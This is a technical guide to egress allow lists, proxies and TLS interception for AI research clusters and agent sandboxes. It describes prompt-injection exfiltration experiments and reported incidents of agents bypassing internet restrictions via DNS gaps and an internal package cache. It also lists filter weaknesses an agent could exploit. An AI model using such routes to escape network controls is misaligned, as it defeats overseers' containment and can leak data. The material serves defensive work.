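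The value of such a rule depends on how much the listed program can do. One of NVIDIA's examples gives Node.js read-only access to GitHub's API. Node.js can run any JavaScript file, so the rule covers every such script in the sandbox, not just one known tool. These rules work better when administrators list single-purpose programs and keep them in directories the agent can't change. OpenShell makes standard program directories such as /usr read-only by default.

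### Building the list from logged traffic

Researchers rarely know every host their software contacts, so administrators often record traffic before they block any. CoreWeave, a cloud provider for AI work, recommends starting Cilium in audit mode, which logs the connections a policy would refuse but lets them through. AWS (2025) added a comparable Alert action to its domain lists. AWS's *Use Network Firewall to capture the DNS domain names* describes how to collect the domain names in the SNI field of outbound connections, email them to administrators, and use them to write rules.

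A traffic log shows which domains workloads contacted, but not whether they needed to. Some connections may come from telemetry, forgotten scripts, or already compromised software, and an administrator who copied every domain into the allow list would permit them all. Someone who knows the work should therefore give a reason for each entry, and the log should record which job made each connection so that the administrator knows whom to ask.

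The log will also miss hosts that workloads contact only occasionally. A week of traffic could omit a licence server that a program checks once a month. The recording period should cover a full cycle of the cluster's work, including the start of a new project, when researchers install most of their software. Even then, enforcement will probably break some jobs, and switching it on for one group at a time limits how many fail at once.

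Under AWS's default rule order, an Allow list adds a rule that drops all other traffic, and that rule takes effect before any Alert list. Combining the two would block the traffic that the Alert list was meant to record, so AWS advises against it.

Once enforcement begins, new entries come mainly from refused connections. OpenShell logs the host, port, program and reason for each refusal, and NVIDIA recommends repeatedly reading these logs, editing the policy and loading it into the running sandbox. Another NVIDIA system, NemoClaw, prompts an operator to approve or deny each unlisted destination as the request arrives, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. This suits one person supervising one agent, but on a cluster with thousands of jobs, the operator would face a stream of prompts and might start approving them without much thought.

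### A training job, request by request

Suppose a training job runs on a compute node whose only route to the internet is a forward proxy that does not decrypt traffic. The job is invented, but it uses real host names except for the last one. The allow list has three rules, all with exact names and limited to port 443:

- **packages:** pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org
- **models:** huggingface.co, cas-server.xethub.hf.co and us.aws.cdn.hf.co
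- **metrics:** api.wandb.ai, which receives data for Weights & Biases

The proxy logs the time, job, destination, decision and matching rule, followed by the amount of data sent out and received.

| What the job does | Decision | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up a package | Allow | `10:02:11 job-8141 pypi.org:443 allow packages out=3KB in=60KB` |
| Downloads the package | Allow | `10:02:12 job-8141 files.pythonhosted.org:443 allow packages out=2KB in=4MB` |
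| Lists a model's files | Allow | `10:02:40 job-8141 huggingface.co:443 allow models out=6KB in=35KB` |
| Finds the pieces of each file | Allow | `10:02:41 job-8141 cas-server.xethub.hf.co:443 allow models out=9KB in=2MB` |
| Downloads the pieces | Allow | `10:02:42 job-8141 us.aws.cdn.hf.co:443 allow models out=900KB in=15GB` |
| Sends training metrics | Allow | `10:09:05 job-8141 api.wandb.ai:443 allow metrics out=3MB in=200KB` |
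| Reports usage of a data-loading library | Refuse | `10:09:30 job-8141 telemetry.example.com:443 deny no-rule out=0 in=0` |

For the first request, the proxy finds pypi.org under "packages" and connects. The package index then directs pip to a file on files.pythonhosted.org, so pip needs a second connection, and the proxy must decide whether to allow it.

Downloading the model takes three connections to three hosts. If the list had included only huggingface.co, the job would have found the model and then failed to download it. Such partial failures are common when a list uses exact names, and they are easy to diagnose because the log shows the refused host seconds after the permitted one.

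The last request comes from a library that reports usage to its developer. The proxy finds no matching rule, returns a 403 error and opens no outside connection. A poorly written library may then stop the job instead of carrying on without reporting. If the research doesn't need the report, the researcher can turn it off in the library's settings, so the administrator doesn't have to add the host to the allow list.

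The log shows that the job sent 3 MB to Weights & Biases, but not what the data was. METR's proxy decrypts requests to named hosts, so its log includes the method (whether the program asked to fetch or send something) and the path, along with the server's status code and the matching rule. By default, sandboxes can only fetch from listed hosts, so sending metrics would need a separate rule. Enforcement doesn't depend on the log, but METR warns that the log can lose records, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a job made no request.

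## What an allow list prevents and what it leaves open

In the training job above, the proxy refused the telemetry connection based only on the host's absence from the allow list. This check prevents many ordinary problems, but it does much less to limit what a workload does with the hosts on the list.

### What a refusal prevents

Malware written for many victims usually connects to a server its author controls. The author doesn't know which hosts a particular cluster permits, so that server is very unlikely to be on the allow list. The malware can still delete files or waste processor time, but it can't fetch instructions or send out what it has stolen. The log also records the refused connection next to the job that made it, which may be the first sign of a bad package. The list is less effective against an attacker who has studied one cluster and picked a service that cluster permits.

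Accidental leaks are probably more common than deliberate ones. A researcher may reuse a script that still copies results to a former employer's storage, or install a library that attaches part of its input to crash reports. With default deny, both uploads fail. An accidental upload to a permitted site still goes through, for example if someone publishes a private dataset on a host the cluster uses every day.

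The web pages, documents and code that an agent reads may contain text written to look like instructions, which is called prompt injection. The planted text often includes an address and an instruction to send something there. If the address isn't on the allow list, the request fails even when the agent follows the instruction.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which describes a sandbox for its coding agent Claude Code, says that with limits on both files and network access, "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The product's documentation is more cautious and warns that any setup that allows outbound traffic can still leak data the agent can read. The warning is the better guide for a research cluster, because its allow list will always permit traffic to some domains.

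### The "Silent Egress" experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from eBay, tested an allow list against instructions planted in web pages. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and all the tests ran on local machines. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarise a web page. The software fetched the page and gave the model its text and a made-up secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address, where a server recorded whatever arrived.

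The researchers ran 16 variations of the attack 30 times each. In 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent), the agent sent at least one request to the collecting server. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer to the user looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed them. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

They then took one variation that had succeeded every time and added defences, again with 30 runs each.

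| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow list | 100% | 0% |

The allow list did not change the agent's behaviour. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the check blocked it each time. The warning changed the agent's behaviour in only a third of runs. When tags were added to the warning, there were three fewer leaks out of 30, which is too small a difference to show that the tags helped.

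There were zero leaks in 30 runs. The check compared each domain with four permitted names, and the attacker's domain was deliberately not one of them, so working code would give zero leaks in any number of runs. The sample size hardly matters here, although zero in 30 would normally be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how unreliable the prompt-level defences were than of how an allow list performs in practice.

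The test also left out most of what makes real lists difficult. Three of the four permitted names belonged to an imaginary company and the fourth was example.com, so the list had no site where a stranger could collect data. The agent's own web tool enforced the list, so a program that connected without the tool would have escaped the check. A gateway would have caught it. Lan and colleagues tested only web requests, not name lookups.

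The researchers also made the attack easy by leaving the secret in plain view and keeping the standing instructions very short. They argue that larger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they didn't test any, and a model trained to resist planted instructions could do better. The allow list result should carry over to other models more easily than the prompt results, provided the agent can't get around the enforcement point.

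### Permitted sites that accept uploads from anyone

Many of the sites researchers need let anyone with a free account publish. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, gives the npm registry of JavaScript packages, GitHub and Google Docs as examples. A workload that can upload to such a site can put data where outsiders can read it, and the host name is the same whichever account receives the upload. Docker and Anthropic warn in their documentation that github.com could let data leak this way. None of the three companies says how often this happens, but the weakness follows from how the services work.

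The simplest remedy is to remove the need for the site. If jobs only install packages, an internal mirror can supply them, so the jobs never contact the public registry. A mirror of reviewed material also helps against an inbound risk, which is that a page on a permitted site can contain new instructions for an agent.

If a site has to stay on the list, the organisation can allow only read requests to it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits an agent to three HTTP methods (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS), which blocks ordinary uploads. However, a read request still carries some data, and some services store that data, so the setting is safest for sites that only return files. The proxy has to decrypt an HTTPS connection to check the method or the account.

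Listing exact host names can sometimes allow downloads while blocking uploads, without decrypting traffic. PyPI, the Python package index, accepts new packages at upload.pypi.org, which is not one of the two hosts in the training job's list. The job can therefore install packages but not publish them, whereas `*.pypi.org` would permit both. The npm registry uses a single host for both, so a host name rule can't allow installing while blocking publishing.

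Anthropic lists permissive credentials for allowed domains among the risks of running an agent. A job that only downloads code from GitHub doesn't need a token with write access. Removing that token protects the organisation's own repositories, but it doesn't prevent an upload to somebody else's account. Preventing that requires restricting which accounts the job can reach or taking GitHub off the allow list.

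### Wildcards that cover other people's hosts

Wildcards for large cloud providers' domains carry the same risk as the Baseten example, on a much larger scale. An entry such as `*.amazonaws.com` covers resources belonging to any Amazon customer, including one who has just signed up. PromptArmor found that people usually add these entries to let an agent reach one particular storage bucket or machine.

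Cloudera's allow list for Hugging Face shows how a broad entry can be added for a good reason. Ten of the eleven entries stay within huggingface.co and hf.co, which Hugging Face controls. The last is `*.cloudfront.net`, for Amazon's content delivery network CloudFront. Without it, downloads of any model files served from CloudFront would fail. But CloudFront by default gives each customer's site a name ending in cloudfront.net, so the entry also admits sites unrelated to Hugging Face, and far more sites in total than the other ten entries combined.

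Cloudera's allow list includes a single GitHub repository, github.com/cloudera/Model-Hub, for its model catalogue. A filter that checks only host names can't limit access to that path, so an administrator who needs the catalogue must permit all of github.com, decrypt the traffic to check the path, or copy the catalogue onto the internal network. Cloudera wrote the list for installations it calls "air-gapped", a term that normally means having no outside connection.

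The remedy is to replace the wildcard with exact names where possible. One of the download hosts METR names, us.aws.cdn.hf.co, is missing from Cloudera's list. The hosts may have changed since Cloudera wrote the list, in which case some clusters may no longer need the CloudFront entry. An administrator can find out by removing the wildcard for a small group of jobs and checking which connections are refused.

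If the wildcard is necessary, only one machine needs it. That machine can import models into an internal mirror and hold no unreleased weights or sensitive credentials, while every other workload gets an allow list without the wildcard. For the organisation's own cloud storage, a private link limited to its own buckets also avoids the need for a wildcard.

Narrowing the wildcard doesn't limit what users can do on the hosts that are still allowed. Hugging Face itself lets users publish models and datasets, so the rules for sites that accept uploads still apply to it.

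### Names that do not match the destination

Like the SNI filters described earlier, Claude Code's proxy by default relies on the hostname the client supplies. It doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the list. Ordinary software supplies the true name to connect to the right site, so accidental uploads and routine telemetry are unlikely to get past the filter this way. The gap matters mainly when an attacker or a capable agent tries to mislead the filter.

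A forward proxy closes part of the gap because it looks up the address itself. But when one provider serves many customers from the same machines, the proxy can't confirm which customer's site answers, even though the connection reaches the right provider.

For users who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that terminates the TLS connection and inspects the traffic. Such a proxy can refuse a request if the domain name inside it differs from the one the proxy approved. An organisation that doesn't want to decrypt traffic can keep shared content networks off the allow list and mirror what it needs from them.

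### Name lookups and other supporting traffic

Connecting to a permitted host also depends on name lookups, clock synchronisation and sometimes a check that a certificate is still valid. Administrators tend to treat this supporting traffic as routine infrastructure. If the allow list covers only web connections, the supporting traffic may leave the cluster under looser rules or none. Name lookups deserve the most attention, because almost every workload makes them and the resolver may pass their contents to servers outside the cluster.

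In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service through a gap in name-lookup filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

The remedy is to deny DNS lookups by default too, as OpenAI later did by allowing only listed names. In Cilium, for example, the administrator has to write this rule separately, because a strict connection rule doesn't narrow a permissive lookup rule.

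In a cluster with a forward proxy, workloads need to look up only internal names, so their resolver can block all queries from leaving the cluster. The proxy should check a name against the list before looking it up. To test this, an administrator can request an unlisted name from inside a workload and confirm that no query leaves the cluster.

Protocols other than HTTP and HTTPS need a rule too. Docker blocks raw TCP and UDP connections from its sandboxes to outside services. A cluster can meet most of its remaining needs for these protocols internally, for example by running its own time server.

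### Internal services with internet access

Transitive access means reaching the internet through a permitted service that has its own internet access. The workload connects only to an internal address, which its rules allow, and the service makes the outside connection under different rules. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet through an internal package service they had permission to use.

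A workload's own list therefore understates what it might reach, because each service on the list may contact other hosts, which may contact others in turn. For example, a sandbox might be allowed to contact only a package cache and a metrics collector. If the collector can contact one internal database and the cache can contact any outside host on port 443, the sandbox's two-entry list gives it a possible path to that database and to every website that uses the normal HTTPS port.

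This is an upper bound, since a cache that works properly fetches only packages. A flaw or a careless setting could bring the actual reach closer to the bound. Prompt patching helps with known flaws, but nobody can patch a flaw before someone has found it. The safer course is to reduce what the service itself can reach:

- **A list for the service:** The cache gets its own default-deny list, limited to the package hosts it needs.
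- **No outside route:** A separate import process fetches approved packages and copies them to a mirror that can't connect to the internet. Researchers may then wait some hours for a new package.
- **No access:** Workloads that don't need the service lose permission to contact it.

People can disagree about which workloads need a service. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security firm LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for the agents in the July evaluation. OpenAI had granted it so that its models could install certain software packages. A mirror filled in advance would have supplied any package somebody had thought to include, without a live connection.

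OpenAI has since adopted a useful test for such designs: compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself open a way to the internet. A cache with its own unrestricted route fails this test, but a mirror passes if it has no route and can't change the network rules that isolate it.

Outside services can create transitive access too. For example, a hosted model with a web-search feature can contact sites that are not on the cluster's allow list. The organisation can turn the feature off in its account settings, or permit only a version of the service without it.

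### Reviewing the service behind a name

Adding a domain to an allow list permits every use of the service behind it. A reviewer who checks only that the domain belongs to a reputable company will approve github.com without asking who else can receive data there. PromptArmor suggests asking whether customers can obtain their own addresses under the domain and whether the service accepts data under an account or at a location that an outsider controls. For small sites, it also matters who runs the domain and how long they have had a good reputation. A reviewer should also ask whether the service can make outbound connections.

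The table applies these questions to the training job's list, along with the CloudFront wildcard and the package cache.

| Entry | What it can grant beyond the intended use | Narrower arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org | Downloads of unreviewed packages that anyone may publish | Mirror of approved packages |
| huggingface.co | Uploads to accounts outside the organisation | Read-only requests or a single import machine |
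| api.wandb.ai | Sending data other than metrics, possibly to another account | Tracking server inside the cluster |
| `*.cloudfront.net` | Connections to other customers' sites | Exact host names |
| Package cache with an outside route | Any host the cache can reach | Mirror with no outside route |

The metrics service is the hardest of these to restrict from outside because its purpose is to receive data, so a read-only rule would break it. A volume limit would protect large models but not credentials, which are small. If the organisation can't run its own tracking server, it needs to inspect what the job sends or accept the remaining risk.

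Ready-made lists need the same review. OpenAI's preset of common dependency hosts saves an administrator from looking up each one, but whoever chooses the preset approves every service on it. Small additions made during a task also need care. When Claude Code blocks a connection, the user can allow it once or add it permanently. Allowing it once is better for a download that nobody expects to repeat.

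A review can also go out of date. A domain may change hands, or a service that only served files may start to accept uploads. Each entry therefore needs an owner and an expiry date. On that date, the owner can review the service again and check the log to see whether any job still uses it.

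## How TLS interception works

A proxy has to read a request to tell whether it downloads code from github.com or uploads private code there, and it can read the request only if the encrypted connection ends at the proxy. TLS interception therefore replaces the single connection between workload and server with two, one between the workload and the proxy and one between the proxy and the server. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) calls this technique session splitting and reports that many security products and company gateways use it.

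### One intercepted connection, in order

Suppose the training job from the earlier example needs a package from pypi.org, and its forward proxy now intercepts TLS.

1. The job asks the proxy to open a connection to pypi.org on port 443. The proxy finds the name on the allow list and accepts. The job then sends its TLS greeting, which an ordinary proxy would relay to the real server. This proxy answers the greeting itself.
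2. The proxy looks up the address of pypi.org, connects to it, and sends a new greeting of its own.
3. The real server returns its certificate. The proxy checks the name, the dates and the chain of signatures, and confirms that the server holds the matching private key. If any check fails, the proxy should end the connection here.
4. The proxy creates a substitute certificate for pypi.org, containing a public key whose private half the proxy holds. The organisation's private certificate authority signs it. Proxies commonly reuse a substitute for later connections to the same host.
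5. The job receives the substitute and runs its normal checks. The name is right, and the signature leads to an authority in the job's trust store, so the job accepts the certificate.
6. The job sends its request. The proxy decrypts it and compares it with the policy.
7. If the policy permits the request, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the real server. The response comes back through the proxy, which can check that too.

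Some proxies create the substitute certificate before they contact the server. Checking the server's real certificate first is safer, because the proxy can then refuse a bad one before the job has sent anything.

The two sessions have different keys. In the notation used earlier, the job picks a secret number *a*, the server picks *b*, and the proxy picks *c* for the job's side and *d* for the server's side. The job and the proxy derive their keys from gᵃᶜ, and the proxy and the server derive theirs from gᵇᵈ. Nobody computes gᵃᵇ, so the job and the server never share a key. The request is readable inside the proxy, but an observer on either side still sees only encrypted data.

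The proxy needs the private authority because it doesn't have pypi.org's private key. An organisation that inspects traffic to its own servers can more simply load the servers' genuine certificates and private keys into the inspecting device, which then doesn't need substitutes. NIST's *Build Implementation* describes a laboratory set-up that works this way.

Certificate authorities that browsers trust by default may not issue certificates for interception, and browser makers have penalised some that did. Interception therefore works only on machines whose trust stores the organisation controls. Adding the organisation's private authority to every trust store on a cluster takes significant work, which is part of running these controls.

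Interception also prevents the job from checking the real server or choosing how strongly the proxy encrypts the second connection, because the job receives only the substitute certificate. If the proxy accepts an expired or forged certificate, the job still receives a valid substitute and can't detect the problem. Products have had faults of this kind. Some designs pass the real certificate back to the client, but De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot give these only half marks for server authentication because the client still has to trust the proxy to pass on the right one.

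### What the proxy can read and the rules this permits

Once the proxy has decrypted a request, it can apply rules to every part of it. The repository in this table is invented.

| Part of the request | Example | Rule it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | `github.com/example-lab/trainer.git` | Allow only the laboratory's own repositories |
| Method | GET to fetch, PUT or POST to send | Allow downloads but no uploads |
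| Headers | An access token, or the stated size of the body | Allow only the laboratory's own token, or bodies below a certain size |
| Body | The file or text being sent | Refuse anything that contains a known secret |

An administrator can write a rule on the full URL that permits the one GitHub repository on Cloudera's allow list and blocks the rest of github.com.

A rule that permits downloads but not uploads usually starts with the HTTP method, but the method doesn't always match the direction of the data. Git, which most researchers use to manage code, sends a POST request when it downloads a repository over HTTPS, because it has to list the parts it already has. A proxy that refused every POST would break these downloads. The administrator can instead write the rule for the path, which ends in `git-upload-pack` for downloads and `git-receive-pack` for uploads (the names are from the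 server's point of view).

How the proxy identifies the account on a shared site depends on the site. On GitHub, the account name is the first part of the path. Other services determine the account from the access token, so the proxy has to check or supply the token. Microsoft and Google also let business customers have the proxy add a header that lists the permitted organisations, and the service rejects logins to any others. The workload can't remove the header because the proxy adds it after the request has left the workload.

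Decryption also lets the proxy set different size limits for different kinds of request to the same host. Suppose each job may send 50 MB of metrics a day to Weights & Biases. At that rate, one job would need about 85 years to send out a model the size of Kimi K3, but a thousand jobs would need a month, so the destination also needs a limit on the total sent by all jobs.

Many requests include the size of their body in a header, so the proxy can refuse an oversized request before forwarding any of it. Without that header, the proxy has to count the data as it arrives. It may already have forwarded part of the body when the count reaches the limit, unless it holds the body back until it is complete.

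Content matching needs the same delay, because the proxy can't recall bytes it has already forwarded. Before forwarding the body, the proxy searches it for text the organisation never wants to send, such as the standard opening line of a private key file, the known prefix of an access token, or a marker string that staff have planted in confidential documents. Searching first is practical for a few megabytes of metrics, but would be slow for very large uploads. An administrator can combine the two rules by refusing any body too large to search.

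### A permitted host and a refused upload

Suppose the administrator adds github.com to the training job's allow list because the job starts by downloading the laboratory's training code. The policy for github.com has two rules. The code-read rule permits downloads from any repository under the example-lab account, and the code-write rule permits uploads only to that account. The proxy's log now includes each request's method and path.

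| What the job does | Decision | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the laboratory's code | Allow | `10:01:30 job-8141 github.com:443 POST /example-lab/trainer.git/git-upload-pack allow code-read out=4KB in=18MB` |
| Tries to upload code to an outside account | Refuse | `11:20:16 job-8141 github.com:443 GET /outside-account/copy.git/info/refs?service=git-receive-pack deny code-write out=0 in=0` |

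The second request passes the name check because github.com is on the list, so the proxy sets up both TLS sessions and reads the path. The last part of the path shows that Git is preparing an upload, and the first part is an account other than example-lab, so the proxy returns a 403 error and does not forward the request.

Git begins an upload by requesting a list of the branches already on the server. The proxy blocks this request, so Git never sends the code. Because the request is a GET, a rule based only on the HTTP method would allow it and block the upload one step later, when Git sends the POST request containing the code.

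Without decryption, the log entry would have looked the same as one for an upload to the laboratory's own account.

### Credentials that the workload never holds

An intercepting proxy can change requests as well as read them, so it can add credentials. For example, an administrator can store the laboratory's Weights & Biases key at the proxy and give the job a placeholder, since many programs won't start without a key. When the job sends its metrics, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and encrypts the request for the server.

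A tampered package or a misdirected agent on the compute node then has no key to steal, and staff can replace the key in one place without changing any jobs. Because the proxy discards any key the job supplies, the metrics can reach only accounts that the laboratory's key can access. This closes much of the gap left by the allow list, which permits traffic to api.wandb.ai regardless of which customer's account receives it.

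The job can still use the key through the proxy, so if the key can delete projects, any job whose requests the proxy forwards can delete them too. The laboratory should issue a key with few permissions, limit the HTTP methods and paths that the proxy allows, and turn off public projects in the account so that outsiders can't read what jobs send there.

Some services require more than replacing a header. Amazon's S3 storage normally requires a signature that the client calculates from the request and a secret key, so the proxy has to calculate the signature itself. The proxy also stores valuable secrets, so it needs stronger protection than the workloads it serves.

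### Pinning, mutual TLS, QUIC and Encrypted Client Hello

A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only a particular certificate or key, so it rejects the substitute certificate and drops the connection, even though the private authority is in the trust store. A 2015 standard let websites tell browsers which keys to pin, but the major browsers have since dropped it, and pinning is now used mainly in individual applications. Common research tools such as pip and Git don't pin by default. For a program that does, the administrator can add the private authority to its pins if the program allows it, relay its connections without decrypting them, or supply what it needs from an internal mirror.

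With mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity with a certificate, by signing a record of the handshake that includes the key exchange. Mutual TLS is optional in TLS 1.3, and companies use it mostly between their own services. When a proxy intercepts the connection, the job signs its handshake with the proxy, and that signature is not valid in the proxy's separate handshake with the server. The proxy can instead hold the client's certificate and private key and sign on the job's behalf, which is another form of credential injection. If the organisation doesn't want the key at the proxy, it has to exempt the host from decryption.

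QUIC is a newer protocol for web traffic that has TLS 1.3 built in and runs over UDP, whereas older web traffic uses TCP. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the standard for QUIC in 2021 and for HTTP/3, the version of the web protocol that runs on it, in 2022. A proxy can split a QUIC connection into two sessions just as it splits a TCP one, but it needs software written for QUIC, which many proxies lack. Network operators therefore usually block QUIC at the network boundary. Browsers and other clients then normally fall back to TCP, which websites continue to support. On a cluster where workloads can contact only the forward proxy, default deny already blocks QUIC.

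Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the name in the SNI field but not the request that follows. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French internet engineer, writes in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) that one reason to hide the name is that some censors, including in Russia, use it to block sites. ECH has been a Proposed Standard, the first of the IETF's two levels, since March 2026. A companion standard from the same month describes how a client gets the necessary key through DNS before it connects.

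Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) has little effect on a cluster that uses a forward proxy. The proxy still gets the real host name from the job's request, and a resolver that answers only for internal names never gives the job an ECH key. A gateway that relies on Server Name Indication (SNI) is more affected and may apply the wrong rule. Its operator can configure the cluster's resolver to omit ECH keys. If a client still has a key, an intercepting gateway can answer under the provider's name, and a client that trusts the private certificate authority can then retry without ECH. A gateway that can't establish the real host name should refuse the connection.

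### Why most alternatives don't suit outbound traffic

Researchers and companies have proposed many other ways to let a third party read TLS traffic. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot compare about 30 of them on 27 criteria and sort them into four groups:

- **Session splitting and key sharing:** One end of the connection accepts a proxy's certificates or hands over its keys.
- **Content delegation:** A website authorises another company, usually a content delivery network, to answer for it.
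- **Three-way handshakes:** A modified version of TLS includes the inspecting device as a declared participant with limited permissions.
- **Privacy-preserving inspection:** The device searches encrypted data, or runs inside protected hardware that limits what its operator can learn.

Some later designs would limit what a device can read. mcTLS, which uses a three-way handshake, would let the two ends give a device access to a request's headers but not its body. It requires new software at both ends. BlindBox lets a device search for keywords without decrypting everything else, but it requires the server to take an active part, and it took 97 seconds to set up a connection with 3,000 search rules.

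The survey identifies 19 reasons for wanting access to decrypted traffic and finds that none has the support of people at both ends of the connection. A laboratory wants to stop its data from leaking through PyPI or GitHub, but the operators of those sites would gain little from rebuilding their servers to help. Session splitting requires changes only to the workloads, which the laboratory controls. This probably explains its popularity better than any technical merit does.

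An observer can learn some things about encrypted traffic without decrypting it. The size and timing of packets can reveal which page a person is visiting, and the survey cites work that identified Netflix videos from packet headers alone. Details of the TLS handshake can also help distinguish malicious software from ordinary programs. These methods are good for raising alarms, but they yield only probabilities, and enforcing a rule such as "only our own GitHub account" requires the actual account name.

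### Decrypting only some connections

With full interception, the proxy decrypts every connection it permits. With selective interception, it decrypts connections to some hosts and relays the rest, choosing by host name before it decrypts anything.

The training job shows how much decryption this can avoid. Its packages come from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, neither of which accepts new packages from users, so the proxy can relay those connections without decrypting them. It needs to decrypt github.com, huggingface.co, cas-server.xethub.hf.co and api.wandb.ai, because they can receive data. The proxy can also relay the largest transfer, the 15 GB model from us.aws.cdn.hf.co, once the administrator has confirmed that this host only serves files. It then decrypts about 23 MB of the job's more than 15 GB of traffic, or roughly 0.15 percent.

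Relayed hosts get only the name check, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section. Relaying a site for convenience, for example because one program pins its certificate, can therefore reopen an upload path. A narrower exemption would cover only the job that runs that program. Organisations also exempt some hosts to protect staff privacy, such as medical or banking sites, but few compute jobs have a reason to contact those.

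### Exporting keys from the workload

A workload can also keep its direct TLS session with the real server and give a copy of the session's keys to an inspecting device. Chrome, Firefox and recent versions of Python can write these keys to a file if an administrator sets the SSLKEYLOGFILE environment variable. The survey describes LOCKS, a research design that sends the keys to a device on the network, which uses them to filter traffic.

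Unlike session splitting, this method lets the workload check the real server's certificate itself, so pinning and mutual TLS continue to work and no private authority is necessary. However, every program has to hand over its keys. Many have no feature for this, and malicious software can withhold them. A gateway can compensate by holding each connection until the keys arrive and refusing it if they don't. Anyone who obtains the key file and a recording of the traffic can read the contents, so programs should send keys straight to the device over a protected channel, and the device should delete them when it no longer needs them.

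### Passive decryption and TLS 1.3

Many organisations used to read traffic on their internal networks without splitting connections, by giving a monitoring device copies of the packets and of each server's long-term private key. In the older RSA key exchange, the client chose a random secret and encrypted it under the server's public key. A device with the private key could decrypt that secret, derive the session keys, and read the rest of the session.

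The method was convenient but dangerous. One stored key decrypts past, present and future traffic for as long as the server uses it (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*), so a thief who copied the key could also decrypt recordings made months earlier.

TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange. The client and server now normally choose new numbers *a* and *b* for each session, compute gᵃᵇ, and then delete *a* and *b*. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange to prove the server's identity, so a copy of that key no longer helps anyone decrypt the traffic. This property, forward secrecy, was already available in TLS 1.2, but operators could choose not to use it.

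In response to the change, the banking industry promoted a variant called Enterprise TLS that made passive reading possible again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it. NIST looked for ways organisations could adopt TLS 1.3 and keep their monitoring. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the results in September as the final version of a guide, SP 1800-37, which demonstrates session splitting and two passive designs.

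The first gives the server a "bounded-lifetime" key. A central key system generates *b* and sends it to both the server and the decrypting device. The server uses the same *b* for every connection during a fixed period. A network tap copies the packets to the device, which reads gᵃ from the greeting and uses *b* to compute gᵃᵇ. Anyone who steals *b* can read all the server's sessions from that period, so the key system replaces it frequently to limit the damage. This works if the system also deletes old keys it has no reason to keep.

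In the second design, the server chooses a new *b* for each connection as usual. A program on the server captures the resulting session key and sends it to the device, along with a random number from the client's greeting that identifies the session. A stolen key exposes only one session. The drawback is that each connection adds another key to store.

Investigators can also use both designs to decrypt stored traffic later. An analyst picks a suspicious connection and requests its key. With bounded-lifetime keys, the central system can calculate the session key, so the analyst's software never receives the server's key. NIST's laboratory encrypted stored keys under a master key held in dedicated security hardware and moved keys only over a separate network with limited access.

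Neither design can read a job's connection to pypi.org, because both need an agent on the server, and the laboratory doesn't run PyPI's servers. NIST's *Now Available* gives the guide's scope as application servers in an enterprise's own data centres. On a research cluster, that could include an internal mirror, a tracking server or the storage that holds model weights. A server can log its own requests without this equipment, so passive decryption is most useful where security staff want a record that doesn't rely on the logs of many separate servers.

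A passive device also can't stop a request, because it reads a copy while the original continues to its destination. In an IETF draft, Andreasen distinguishes devices that monitor traffic from inline devices, which can stop data exfiltration or block malicious addresses.

| Method | Who must cooperate | Works for outside sites | Can refuse a request | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full interception | Workloads | Yes | Yes | Conflicts with pinning and mutual TLS |
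| Selective interception | Workloads | Yes | Yes, but by name only on relayed hosts | Someone must decide which hosts to decrypt |
| Key export from workloads | Each program | Yes | Only with an in-line gateway | Many programs can't export keys |
| Bounded-lifetime server keys | Own servers | No | No | One stolen key exposes a whole period |
| Session keys from servers | Own servers | No | No | Many keys to store and protect |

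Selective interception is usually the best of these for outbound traffic from a research cluster. It applies detailed rules to the hosts that can receive data and leaves most of the traffic volume encrypted end to end. Full interception makes more sense for workloads with access to unreleased weights or sensitive credentials, where a mistake about which hosts accept uploads would be serious.

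## What inspection detects, what it misses and the weaknesses it adds

Decryption lets a proxy read requests, but the proxy then needs rules to tell ordinary uploads from leaks. It also becomes responsible for security checks that the workload used to make.

### What content checks catch

Inspection works best when the proxy looks for exact matches. It can find token prefixes and the opening lines of private key files with few mistakes. It can detect the organisation's own credentials even more accurately if staff give it a hash of each live credential (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the credential). The proxy then hashes any token-like string in a request and compares the result with that list. A match is almost certainly a real credential, whereas a pattern alone also matches the dummy keys that programmers put in tests and documentation.

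A marker string in confidential files also works well if it is random and long enough. Ten million requests with an average body of 2 KB contain about 20 billion positions where a match could begin. In random-looking data, such as compressed files, a 4-byte marker would appear by chance about five times, and a 16-byte marker practically never. The marker doesn't protect unmarked files or copies that leave out the marked part.

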